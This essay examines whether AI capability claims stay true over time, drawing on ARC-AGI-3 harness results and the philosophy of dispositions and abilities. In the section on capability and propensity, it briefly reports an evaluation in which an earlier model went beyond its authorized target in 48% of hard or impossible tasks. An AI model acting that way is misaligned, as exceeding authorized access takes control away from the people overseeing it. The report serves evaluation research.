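# Whether the capabilities of learned systems can be treated as stable over time in evaluation

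## What does an evaluation report claim when it says a model can do something?

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tests how the system behaves on chosen tasks. Developers and independent testers publish reports of their evaluations, which customers and regulators use to judge what a system is good for and what harm it could do. Many of the conclusions are about capabilities, the things a system can do. Evaluators usually state these conclusions in the present tense without a date, for example that a model can write working software or cannot help a novice make a toxin. Whether such a conclusion stays true depends on what kind of property a capability is.

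OpenAI reported a typical result in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 post launching the model, which it said "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed when they first played the same games.

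The 99.9% figure describes completed runs. The claim that "Astra can master unfamiliar games as efficiently as a person" goes further, because it also covers games nobody gave the model and days when nobody tested it. What would have made that claim true in October?

### How training makes a model, and what a test adds

Astra is a language model. Its core is a mathematical function that takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that might come next. The numbers inside the function, called weights, determine how it responds, and the developer sets them by training the model in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the function over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of examples, often of the conduct the developer wants. In reinforcement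 learning, the model produces answers or actions, a grading procedure rewards some of them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and the checkpoint that a product name refers to can change from month to month.

A model's weights do not change in ordinary use, but it can still appear to learn during a task because earlier text remains in its input. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents (models that act step by step using tools) that improve at an ARC-AGI-3 game only in this way, without training on the test games. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and some reusable scripts in files, which they consult later.

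To test a model, an evaluator needs more than its weights: a program to split text into tokens, a sampling method to pick each token from the model's scores, and a prompt that turns the test item into an input. Many tests add tools, a time limit and a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Engineers call the software that connects these parts a harness. Everything around the weights makes up the background conditions of the test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them.

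### Properties that need not show

Philosophers call properties such as fragility and solubility dispositions. A disposition has a stimulus, such as a blow or contact with water, and a manifestation, such as breaking or dissolving. A thing can have the disposition without either ever occurring, so a glass can be fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "ability" and "capability" among the many words for dispositions or for something close to them.

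The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define words like "soluble" through tests. By his rule, if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap accepted that the rule doesn't determine whether sugar that stays dry is soluble. Similarly, a reader who equates a model's capability with its test results has no basis for saying whether the model can do any task outside the test. Later philosophers therefore used a conditional about what would happen. In the simplest version, a thing is disposed to give a response in certain circumstances if and only if it would give that response if those circumstances arose. This version has well-known counterexamples, such as a fragile glass that would survive a blow because it is in thick packing, but most later versions keep some conditional of this kind.

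### Harding and Sharadin's account

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin start their account of model capabilities with a crude procedure: give the model one task under one set of conditions, and credit it with the capability if it succeeds. They illustrate the problem with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so to have the capability he must succeed reliably over a range of vases. The reliability required depends on the capability. If the worry is that a model can produce hate speech, a single success may be enough to matter.

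Kevin might also fail in a dim room and still have the skill. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying skill, from performance, how the skill shows on a particular occasion. The same distinction applies to models. A few worked examples in the prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning or a different sampling method can each raise a model's score without changing its weights. This suggests that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine learning practitioners work with this definition.

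They reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorized the vases in the test, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is no evidence that it can add. Their real example is BERT, an earlier language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores dropped on items designed so that the shortcuts would give wrong answers.

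Their own definition adds a condition to rule such cases out:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across tasks of kind X whenever being directed at X best explains its output.

They use "trying" as shorthand for the if-clause, without assuming that models have intentions, and propose a two-part behavioral test for it. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant to X. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to say 57 fails the first part. Under their protocol, an evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that fail the test for trying, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining answers are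 reliably correct.

Under this definition, an evaluator needs only one suitable set of conditions to show that a model can do something, but would have to rule out every set, including prompts that nobody has thought of yet, to show that it cannot. A sincere claim that a model cannot do something is therefore always partly a judgment about how thorough the search was.

The definition also affects whether a capability claim stays true over time. Harding and Sharadin analyze generic abilities, as in "Jian can hit a home run", and set aside specific ones, as in "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". They also identify a model with its architecture and weights. Together, these choices imply that a capability claim that is true of a model today will still be true in a month, provided the model's name still refers to the same weights.

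Harding and Sharadin's account has weaknesses, some of which they point out. Behavior alone cannot distinguish two skills that produce the same outputs under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input affects the answer, so the second part of the test cannot be applied. The hardest case is a model trained so strongly against a task that no prompt gets it to try. The conditional may then have no clear truth value, and if it is true, the definition implies that the model has a capability many people would say it has lost. Harding and Sharadin suggest a fix from the literature on human ability, which is to require that some action really available to the model would lead to success.

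### Capability, propensity and score

Evaluators call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity, which is separate from how well the model does when it tries. OpenAI reported a propensity alongside the game score. It tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result describes what Astra tends to do, but doesn't establish whether it could break into the off-limits system if someone directed it there.

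The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in educational testing, in which the chance of success on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and the positive number a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside an "ideal band". One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, or $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one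 gambles on the $500, though both may be able to do the multiplication. In experiments on six families of language models, they predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

In the formula, θ is a latent quantity, which evaluators cannot observe and must infer from successes and failures. A benchmark score, by contrast, depends on the mix of items as much as on the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. That average is not enough to estimate the model's chance of solving a given AIME problem, even one known to be very easy or very hard, and it carries over poorly to other mathematics tests. Combining ten simple additions into one item and requiring all ten to be right lowers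 the score without requiring any more skill in arithmetic.

Their alternative is to rate how much each item demands on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and to estimate a model's ability on each scale from how its success rate falls as demand rises. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability. In tests on 15 language models, the method predicted success on single items from unfamiliar benchmarks better than statistical predictors that did not use the ratings. The ability estimates come closer to describing the model than an average score does. But they still depend on the model's answers under particular background conditions, and a poor choice of conditions will lower them just as it lowers a score.

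### One model, two scores

Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score, as became clear in November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one.

The setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. For the September version of Astra, the Standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings. With the adapter, it was at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off.

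Harding and Sharadin hold that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, since identical conditions may hamper one model more than another. On that view, the 100% better reflects what the model can do. ARC Prize keeps a common interface so that models from different companies face the same test, and expects that a future artificial general intelligence (a system that can pick up any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person) should succeed under it. The 70.3% also deserves to be taken seriously because the Standard harness requires the model to decide what is worth writing down, which is a skill in its own right. The lower figure may therefore be a fair measure of a related capability rather than a poor measure of the one behind the 100%. If a report gives either number without its harness, readers can't tell which capability it concerns.

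### Changed weights, changed conditions, new knowledge

When a later result disagrees with an earlier one, the weights may have changed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* appeared on November 17, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra launched. Between the two versions, the best Standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%. The harness was the same, so the gain probably came from the new model. Whether this is one model that improved or two different models depends on what counts as the same model, but a reader who remembered only the name "Astra" would by then have had a result for older weights.

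The conditions may have changed instead, as they do between the 70.3% and 100% figures. Both kinds of change can occur within one test. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agents had nine hours to play, and their files grew as they played. In one submission, Frieder also had the system switch after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning.

A model's score may also change because evaluators have learned more about the model, even though its weights are the same. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so that Sol had to work out the game again each time. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material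 instead of cutting it off. In the same month Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 95.35% for Sol with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. Their procedure was generous, since they reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The harness might also deserve part of the credit, since Harding and Sharadin allow that sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model. But if the skill was Sol's, Sol had it at release, and anyone who concluded from the 13.3% that Sol could not play these games well was wrong from the start.

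## Are dispositions possessed at particular times?

To claim that GPT-5.6 Sol could play the ARC-AGI-3 games well at release, before anyone had built the harness that showed it, is to say that Sol had a disposition at a time when the disposition did not manifest. Such claims make sense only if things have dispositions at particular times. Ordinary speech suggests that they do, since people say a rope is strong when new and weak after years in the sun. But an influential early account of disposition words left out the time.

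### Carnap's rule for "soluble"

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, first considered defining a soluble thing as one that dissolves whenever someone puts it into water. In the logic he was using, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A wooden match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would therefore count as soluble. To avoid this, Carnap gave up on a definition and adopted the rule from the previous section. He called rules of this type reduction sentences. In symbols:

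(x)(t)[Q₁(x,t) ⊃ (Q₃(x) ≡ Q₂(x,t))]

The opening (x)(t) means "for every thing x and every time t", ⊃ means "if ... then", and ≡ means "if and only if". Q₁(x,t) means that x goes into water at t, Q₂(x,t) that x dissolves at t, and Q₃(x) that x is soluble. The formula assigns a time to the test and its result but not to solubility.

Suppose a chemist puts a pellet into water on Monday and it stays whole. By the rule, the pellet is not soluble. Since this conclusion isn't tied to a date, the rule also implies that the pellet will stay whole in water on every other day. Now suppose the chemist heats the pellet overnight, which alters its structure, and on Tuesday it dissolves. By the same rule, the pellet is soluble, so the chemist must accept a contradiction or give up the rule.

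The trouble is easier to see in a consequence of the rule that doesn't mention solubility at all:

(x)(t)(t′)[(Q₁(x,t) and Q₁(x,t′)) ⊃ (Q₂(x,t) ≡ Q₂(x,t′))]

In words, if a thing is put in water at two times, it dissolves both times or neither time. This is a factual claim, and the pellet is a counterexample. Yet a few pages after the solubility example, Carnap argues that a rule of this form has no factual content and is only a convention about how to use a word. In that argument, he applies the words to "space-time-points" instead of lasting bodies. Monday's pellet and Tuesday's pellet then occupy different points, so the two results cannot conflict.

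The same effect can be had for lasting bodies by giving solubility a date:

(x)(t)[Q₁(x,t) ⊃ (Q₃(x,t) ≡ Q₂(x,t))]

Now the pellet is insoluble on Monday and soluble on Tuesday, without contradiction. But a test on Tuesday no longer supports any conclusion about a day when the pellet stays dry. To draw such a conclusion, the chemist needs a further law, for example that pellets of this kind keep their solubility as long as nobody heats them.

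Carnap had already allowed for laws that fill such gaps. To deal with the burned match, he suggested adding the law that two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood did not dissolve, so the match was insoluble too. He thought scientists discover these laws in cases where they can run the test, then extend them by convention to cases where nobody ran it. A law about persistence could work the same way. The chemist tests many pellets before and after storage, finds that storage makes no difference, and extends the result to a pellet that has stayed on the shelf.

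Whether a disposition lasts is then an empirical question, and the answer can differ between dispositions. A steel bar continues to conduct electricity for as long as anyone tests it, but a charged battery gradually loses its power to light a lamp. Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, contrast disposition sentences with reports of passing events such as "this cube is dissolving in water now", and hold that disposition sentences ascribe "stable and enduring properties". A disposition can be enduring in this sense and still be possessed for only a limited period, since the battery's power outlasts any one use but doesn't last forever.

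Dating the predicate also has a weakness. Under the dated rule, every difference between two results counts as a difference in the thing tested, but the pellet may have stayed whole on Monday only because the water was very cold. D'Alessio, in *Dispositions, Reduction Sentences and Causal Conditionals*, argues that cases like this count against Carnap's whole method. Carnap expected scientists to add to their rules as they learned more, but a scientist who discovers that temperature matters has to correct the old rule.

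D'Alessio adds that what a test proves depends on the disposition. Something that dissolves is certainly soluble, but something soluble may fail to dissolve because a necessary condition is missing. Fragility is closer to the reverse. Surviving the highest pressure a laboratory can produce shows that a thing was not fragile, but breaking does not prove that it was, because sturdy things also break under enough force. For magnetism, neither result is conclusive, because friction can hold a piece of iron still beside a magnet, and a sloping surface can make iron slide towards something that isn't magnetic. A chemist with conflicting results therefore has to find out whether the pellet or the test changed, and choosing a notation can't settle that.

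### Dispositions that change under test

The conditional account that replaced Carnap's rule deals better with untested times. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) sets out to refute its simplest version, which he calls the simple conditional analysis. On this analysis, whether a thing has a disposition at time t depends on how it would respond if it underwent the stimulus at t. A dry pellet is therefore soluble on Wednesday if it would have dissolved had someone put it into water that day. The chemist may still need a persistence law as evidence that the pellet was soluble then, but the claim has a definite meaning without one.

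Lewis begins from the fact that "Dispositions come and go". Glass-blowers heat and slowly cool a new joint to make it less fragile, and annoyances can make a calm man irascible until peace and quiet soothe him again. Lewis argues that the stimulus for a disposition could itself cause the disposition to appear or disappear.

The philosopher C. B. Martin invented a device for this purpose, which he called an electro-fink. It is a machine attached to a wire that carries no electrical charge. If a conductor touches the wire, the machine immediately makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, and the simple conditional analysis implies that the wire is live now. But it is dead. Its lack of the disposition is "finkish", meaning that the test would supply the very disposition it was supposed to detect. (A tester who fine-tunes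 a model to find out whether it has a skill runs a similar risk.)

Martin's machine can also run in reverse, leaving a live wire alone until a conductor touches it and making it dead at that moment. This wire has a finkish disposition, meaning one that would vanish if tested. The simple analysis implies that the wire is dead all along, because no current would flow on contact. In both cases, the conditional correctly describes what would happen during the test, but the analysis is wrong about whether the wire is live beforehand.

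One objection is that if the live wire stays live for a moment after contact, current will flow for that moment, and the conditional will be true. If the wire goes dead at the exact instant of contact, the example requires a cause that acts instantaneously, and perhaps nobody should trust their intuitions about something so strange. Lewis replies that many dispositions take time to manifest, such as a wire's disposition to deliver enough current, for long enough, to electrocute someone. If a sensitive circuit breaker lets a little current through but cuts it off before it does harm, the wire had the disposition when contact began and lost it partway through.

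Another objection is that a finkishly fragile thing just has a complicated disposition, namely to become tough when something strikes it. Lewis answers with a story about a sorcerer who takes a liking to a glass that is an exact internal copy of other fragile glasses from the same production line. The sorcerer leaves the glass unchanged but watches it, ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it, before it can break. Lewis argues that if two things are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature, they have the same dispositions. The unprotected glasses are disposed to break when struck and have no disposition to toughen, so he concludes that the same is true of the protected glass and that the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.

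This argument depends on the premise that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they depend only on what a thing is like in itself (and perhaps on the laws of nature). Lewis grants that the simple analysis is also attractive, but he finds it clear that the analysis should be rejected when it conflicts with this premise.

### Lewis's definition, clause by clause

Lewis still uses conditionals to define dispositions. He notes that when a blow breaks a fragile glass, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, jointly cause the breaking. He calls this property a causal basis, and he assumes that every disposition has one. Different fragile things may have different bases. Something is then fragile at a given time if and only if it has some basis for fragility at that time. The definition must still specify what makes a property a basis, while avoiding counterexamples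 that involve finks.

The thing must have the basis, B, at the time t of the claim. Without this requirement, the definition would wrongly count the dead wire as disposed to conduct at noon, when it has no basis for conducting and would acquire one only during the test, if a conductor touched it.

The basis B must also be intrinsic to the object. Lewis illustrates this with Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but the dangerous disposition belongs to his brother. Generative Science gives a similar example, in which Socrates becomes smaller than Theaetetus only because Theaetetus is growing, which requires no disposition in Socrates. It also distinguishes having a basis from having a permanent nature. When we ascribe a power to an object, we suppose only that, at any given time, something about the object explains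 that power.

Lewis adds another clause to handle the live wire on the reverse cycle, which has its basis at noon but would lose it on contact. He asks what would happen if a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept the basis until some later time t′, long enough for the process to finish. The machine would prevent this, but the supposition still makes sense. Even if no current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, it can still be true that current would flow if a conductor touched it and the wire stayed live.

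Whether the wire has the disposition at t depends on whether it has B at t. Keeping B until t′ is only part of the imagined test, so a wire that loses B a moment after noon was nonetheless live at noon. The test keeps only B fixed and allows everything else about the thing to change. This matters because a glass that kept its whole internal character under a blow would not bend, compress or vibrate, and so would never break. Lewis remarks that such a glass would astonish a knowledgeable observer.

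Under the definition so far, x has a disposition at t if it has some intrinsic property B at t and would give the response if it underwent the stimulus and kept B until t′. This is still too weak. Suppose a sturdy green glass would become fragile if struck, and let B be its color. The glass would break if it were struck and stayed green, so it would wrongly qualify as fragile. Because its color has nothing to do with the breaking, Lewis requires that the stimulus and B together cause the response.

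Even that lets in what Lewis calls a finkish partial lack. Suppose a blow breaks a certain kind of glass only if the glass has both a brittle structure and internal tension. One glass has the brittle structure but no tension, and a blow would immediately create the tension. The glass would then break, and its brittle structure would be one of the causes. Yet before the blow the glass lacked something it needed in order to be fragile. Lewis excludes the case by requiring an "x-complete" cause, meaning that B must include every intrinsic property of x that contributes to the response, although causes outside x may contribute too. The full definition then runs as follows:

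A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has an intrinsic property B at t such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

The definition distinguishes a manifestation of a disposition from an event that only looks like one in a test. Suppose a glass is fragile because of one structure, B₁, but a blow would instantly replace B₁ with a different fragile structure, B₂. The glass is fragile before the blow and would break if struck, so the simple analysis gives the right answer. But the breaking would not manifest the fragility the glass had beforehand, because that fragility rested on B₁, which would play no part in the breaking. A test result can therefore agree with an earlier claim about a thing without coming from whatever made the claim true.

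Lewis's definition also helps with the gap that dating left in Carnap's rule. Under this definition, a thing that is fragile today is still fragile tomorrow if it still has the basis for its fragility or has acquired another. Someone who knows the basis and what destroys it can judge, without repeating the test, whether the disposition has lasted. Glassmakers, for example, know that a night in a cupboard does not alter the structure of a wine glass, so they can judge that the glass is still fragile. If nobody knows the basis, the only evidence available without a new test is how similar things have behaved after similar intervals.

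### Is the sorcerer's glass disposed to break?

Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, accepts the sorcerer story but rejects the lesson Lewis draws from it. Philosophers usually treat the everyday word "fragile" as shorthand for a longer phrase such as "disposed to break when struck". Lewis analyzes the longer phrase and takes the result to hold for the everyday word. Hájek thinks that something can be fragile without being disposed to break when struck. The sorcerer's glass is fragile, but it is not disposed to break when struck, because the sorcerer would prevent it from breaking. It is instead disposed to turn into a sturdy glass. We may suppose that the spell would have no effect on some other glasses, so susceptibility to it is a real feature of this one. By the same reasoning, the wire attached to the original electro-fink is dead, yet disposed to conduct on contact.

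Hájek's account conflicts with Lewis's premise about copies, which Hájek argues is false. A match in a kitchen is disposed to light when struck, but an exact copy in a vacuum is not, because there is no oxygen. Hájek would either include the surroundings in the stimulus, as in "disposed to light when struck in air", or ascribe the disposition to the match and its surroundings as one system. He also thinks Lewis is badly placed to object, because in Lewis's own theory what would happen to a thing depends on which possible worlds are most like the actual one, and that comparison covers far more than the thing itself.

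The match is a good example for Hájek, but Lewis can reply that both matches are disposed to light when struck in air, and on that more exact description they are alike, as the premise requires. The two accounts then largely agree about what any match or glass would do, but they differ over what counts as a change. Suppose the sorcerer loses interest and walks away at three o'clock. On Hájek's account, the glass becomes disposed at three to break when struck, although nothing inside it has altered, while on Lewis's it had that disposition all along. Both accounts date the disposition, but for Lewis the date depends on changes in the thing, while for Hájek it can also depend on changes around it. Hájek's position also has a difficulty, because if being fragile is not being disposed to break when struck, then "fragile" needs some other definition.

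Hájek's own counterexamples to the conditional accounts use ordinary glasses rather than machines or sorcerers. A glass with a 90% chance of breaking whenever something strikes it is certainly fragile, but it is false that it *would* break if struck, because it might not. The same is true of a glass that would break if struck anywhere except one small strong spot, since it might be struck there and survive. Hájek calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not show it under the stimulus, and he suspects that nearly all ordinary fragile glasses are like this.

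Weakening "would break" to "would probably break" doesn't solve the problem. In the glass with a strong spot, the chance of breaking is close to zero at the spot and close to one elsewhere, so no single high chance of breaking applies to every blow. Hájek argues that Lewis's definition fails as well. If the 90% glass happens to survive, no property of the glass and the blow jointly caused it to break, so by Lewis's definition it wasn't disposed to break, which is plainly wrong. Hájek prefers to say that dispositions come in degrees and that a thing has one when the degree is high enough for the context. A rattlesnake may count as disposed to attack when provoked even if it attacks less than half the time, because other snakes are much more docile.

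Chance also matters for dating dispositions. Suppose someone strikes the 90% glass twice, and a blow it survives does no damage. The glass has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of surviving the first blow and breaking at the second. If it does, the dated version of Carnap's rule implies that it was not fragile at the first blow and became fragile by the second, though nothing about it changed. Conflicting results can come from a change in the thing, a change in the conditions, or luck. To tell luck from change, a tester has to repeat the test at each time, or know enough about the causal basis to rule out a change.

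### Masks, outside and inside

A glass can also survive a blow while keeping both its fragility and the basis for it. In the standard example, the packed glass from the previous section, the packing absorbs the force and leaves the glass unchanged. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who introduced the example, called such an interference a mask, and Alexander Bird, who found similar cases, called it an antidote. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) describes Bird's example of a uranium pile above critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. If its radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lowers boron rods into the pile to absorb the radiation. This prevents a runaway reaction without altering the uranium.

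A mask and a fink can produce the same test result but affect later tests differently. Turyn explains in *On dispositional masks* that a finkish disposition fails to manifest because the thing has lost it, whereas a masked one fails because something interrupts the chain of causes leading to the manifestation. If packing masks a glass's fragility, unpacking the glass is enough to make it break under the next blow. A glass that a spell has toughened will survive the next blow too, unless something makes it fragile again. Both can happen together, as when a novice sorcerer who doesn't yet trust his spell first wraps the glass in bubble wrap. The glass is then fragile but masked until the blow, when the spell removes its fragility.

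A disposition can also be masked at a particular time without being tested then. Bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility from the moment someone wraps the glass, even if nobody ever drops it. A mask can be partial. Turyn's examples include a lid that keeps most of the heat in a cup of tea and wrapping that cuts the chance of breaking from 100% to 10%. If a wrapped glass breaks anyway, it would be odd to conclude that the wrapping was not a mask, since the same wrapping in the same conditions might have saved another glass. A person deciding how to pack glasses needs to know about the protection beforehand.

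Lewis doubted that masks raise a real issue about dispositions. Poison is roughly defined as "a substance disposed to cause death if swallowed". Someone who also takes the antidote survives, and a believer in masks says that the antidote masks the poison's disposition. Lewis preferred to correct the definition to "if swallowed without its antidote", and suspected that the two accounts differ only in how they describe the case. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen use the same move to defend the simple conditional analysis. They hold that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but is not disposed to break when struck.

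Turyn objects that no such description could be complete, since there is no end to the things that might protect a glass. And if the laws of nature involve chance, a glass might survive even if the description specified every condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a further problem, specific to Lewis. Suppose packing a glass takes away its disposition to break when struck. The packed glass is internally just like an unpacked one, so two exact copies differ in a disposition. That contradicts the premise Lewis used against the simple analysis in the sorcerer case. He can keep the premise by saying the packed glass still has the disposition, but then he needs masks, or something very like them.

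In all these cases the interference comes from outside, but philosophers also disagree about whether it can come from within. Randolph Clarke argues that a thing's own intrinsic properties can mask or fink its dispositions. Choi argues that they can't, at least for dispositions such as fragility. Suppose a glass has a built-in mechanism that hardens it at the first vibration. The argument from copies doesn't help here, because every exact copy contains the same mechanism. Lewis accepts that, on his definition, the glass has two opposite dispositions at once, one to break because of its brittle structure and one not to break because of the mechanism. Choi holds that a glass always protected by its own structure is not fragile.

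Choi has another explanation for some failures that seem to come from within. If a football player called Randy drops the ball on the way to the end zone, nothing inside him need have masked his ability to score, because he has a disposition to score with a probability below one. Turyn agrees about Randy but thinks drunkenness is different, since it is a state of the drinker's own body that interferes with the drinker's abilities. The drunkenness case favors Clarke. A pianist who is too drunk to play on Friday plays well on Saturday without any practice. Someone who denies internal masks could say that the pianist lost the ability and then got it back, but it is simpler to suppose that the training stayed in place while the alcohol interfered with its use. That explanation is available only because the pianist's skill and the alcohol are separable causes. The case for saying that the self-hardening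 glass is really fragile is weaker, because its mechanism never switches off.

### General abilities and their dates

The drunk pianist can play on Friday night in one sense but not in another. Philosophers usually explain this by distinguishing general from specific abilities. A person has a general ability if they can do something across a suitable range of circumstances, and a specific ability if they can do it in their circumstances at a given moment. On Friday night, the pianist has the general ability to play but lacks the specific one, as does a sober pianist locked in a room without a piano. Masks typically remove a specific ability and leave the general one in place.

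A general ability is possessed at particular times. "Ana can play the piano" leaves out the circumstances of any particular performance, but it is still a claim about Ana at the time of speaking. It was false when she was three and had never touched a keyboard, became true gradually as she learned, and may become false again if she has a severe stroke. While it is true, her specific ability to play comes and goes many times a day, as she sleeps, travels or sits down at a piano. "General" describes the range of circumstances in which someone can succeed, not how long the ability lasts.

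If Ana stops playing, nobody can tell from her silence whether she has lost the general ability or merely lacks an opportunity. How she plays when she next has the chance is better evidence. If she sits down after ten years and plays well at once, she probably kept the skill. If she needs lessons from the beginning, she probably lost it and kept at most a disposition to acquire it, which philosophers call a second-order disposition. Many real cases fall between these, because people often relearn an old skill much faster than they first learned it. Something evidently survived in these cases, but whether it was the skill or only part of its basis depends on how much a person must be able to do unaided to count as having the skill. That standard depends on whether we are asking if Ana used to play or if she can perform on Saturday.

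Model capabilities, as Harding and Sharadin define them, are permanent because they identify a model with weights that do not change. These capabilities are general abilities, but general abilities can be gained and lost. Jian, the home-run hitter in their example, could not hit a home run as a baby and may not be able to at eighty. If "the model" instead means something that persists through further training, as Jian persists through growing up, its general capabilities can also start and end on particular dates.

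## Is being able to learn a task a way of being able to do it?

A baby cannot hit a home run but could grow up and learn to. Similarly, a model that has not yet had its last round of training lacks the skills that round will give it, but could learn them. People use "can" both for skills someone already has and for skills they could learn. "She can speak Finnish" normally has the first meaning, while "anyone can speak Finnish if they put in the hours" has the second. A report on what a model can do may use "can" in either sense, and the two senses can give opposite answers for the same weights.

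Aristotle separated being able to learn something from being able to do it in *De Anima* (*On the Soul*), in the fourth century BC. He describes three people. The first knows grammar only in the sense that humans can acquire knowledge. The second has learned grammar and can use it "whensoever he wishes, so long as nothing external hinders him". The third is using it now, on a particular letter A. The first two are both potential knowers, but they become actual knowers in different ways. Learning has to alter the first, whereas the second only starts to use knowledge he already has. Aristotle doubts that starting to use knowledge counts as an alteration at all, since building does not alter a builder. Bowin, in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, calls the step from being able to know to knowing a "first transition", to distinguish it from the step from knowing to contemplating.

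Aristotle also says that leading someone from having knowledge to using it "is not teaching, but properly has some other name". AI evaluators call this elicitation, which means bringing out a capability that a model already has. Aristotle's proviso that nothing external hinders the person covers the pianist locked in a room without a piano, but not the drunk pianist, whose hindrance is internal.

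### Orders of disposition

The philosopher C. D. Broad arranged dispositions in orders. A magnetized iron bar has a first-order disposition to attract iron filings. An unmagnetized bar lacks this disposition, but it is disposed to become magnetic if someone strokes it with a magnet. That is a second-order disposition because it is a disposition to gain another disposition. Higher orders follow in the same way, up to what Broad called "supreme dispositions". Tomas (1951), in *Broad on “Supreme Dispositions”*, notes that Broad sometimes seems to use this term for the defining characteristics of any substance, and at other times perhaps only for those of simple substances.

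Tomas also points out that dispositions can be of a high order, as when chemists make silk from coal tar through a long series of reactions. If the process takes n steps, silk's first-order dispositions are dispositions of order 1 + n in coal tar. With four steps, coal tar has silk's strength and sheen as fifth-order dispositions, which may be true but is not useful for choosing a fabric.

The modern version of Broad's orders comes from the philosopher Barbara Vetter. In *Potentiality and Possibility* (2010), she uses "potentiality" for anything an object can do or undergo, including both dispositions and abilities. Neither Vetter nor her desk can play the violin, but Vetter can learn to. She calls this an iterated ability, an ability to acquire an ability. Giannini and Tugby illustrate the same idea with someone who does not speak Finnish. *Potentialism and S5* uses the theremin, an electronic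 instrument that the speaker could not play if handed one now but could learn to play by practicing.

Vetter defines iterated potentiality in steps. A thing has a one-step potentiality for an outcome if it has a potentiality to be such that the outcome occurs. It has an (n + 1)-step potentiality for the outcome if it has a potentiality to be such that something has an n-step potentiality for that outcome. The "something" need not be the thing itself, so a violin teacher has an iterated potentiality for a student to play. The number of steps has no upper limit. Arguably even a desk has a remote potentiality for violin playing, since its owner could sell it to pay for lessons.

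Vetter considers this reach an advantage because she wants to explain what is possible in general by what things have the potential to do, and many possibilities are several steps away. For example, perhaps nothing today has the potentiality to be a sentient robot, but somebody may have the potentiality to build something that would have it. She still uses the word "potentiality" on its own only for a single step.

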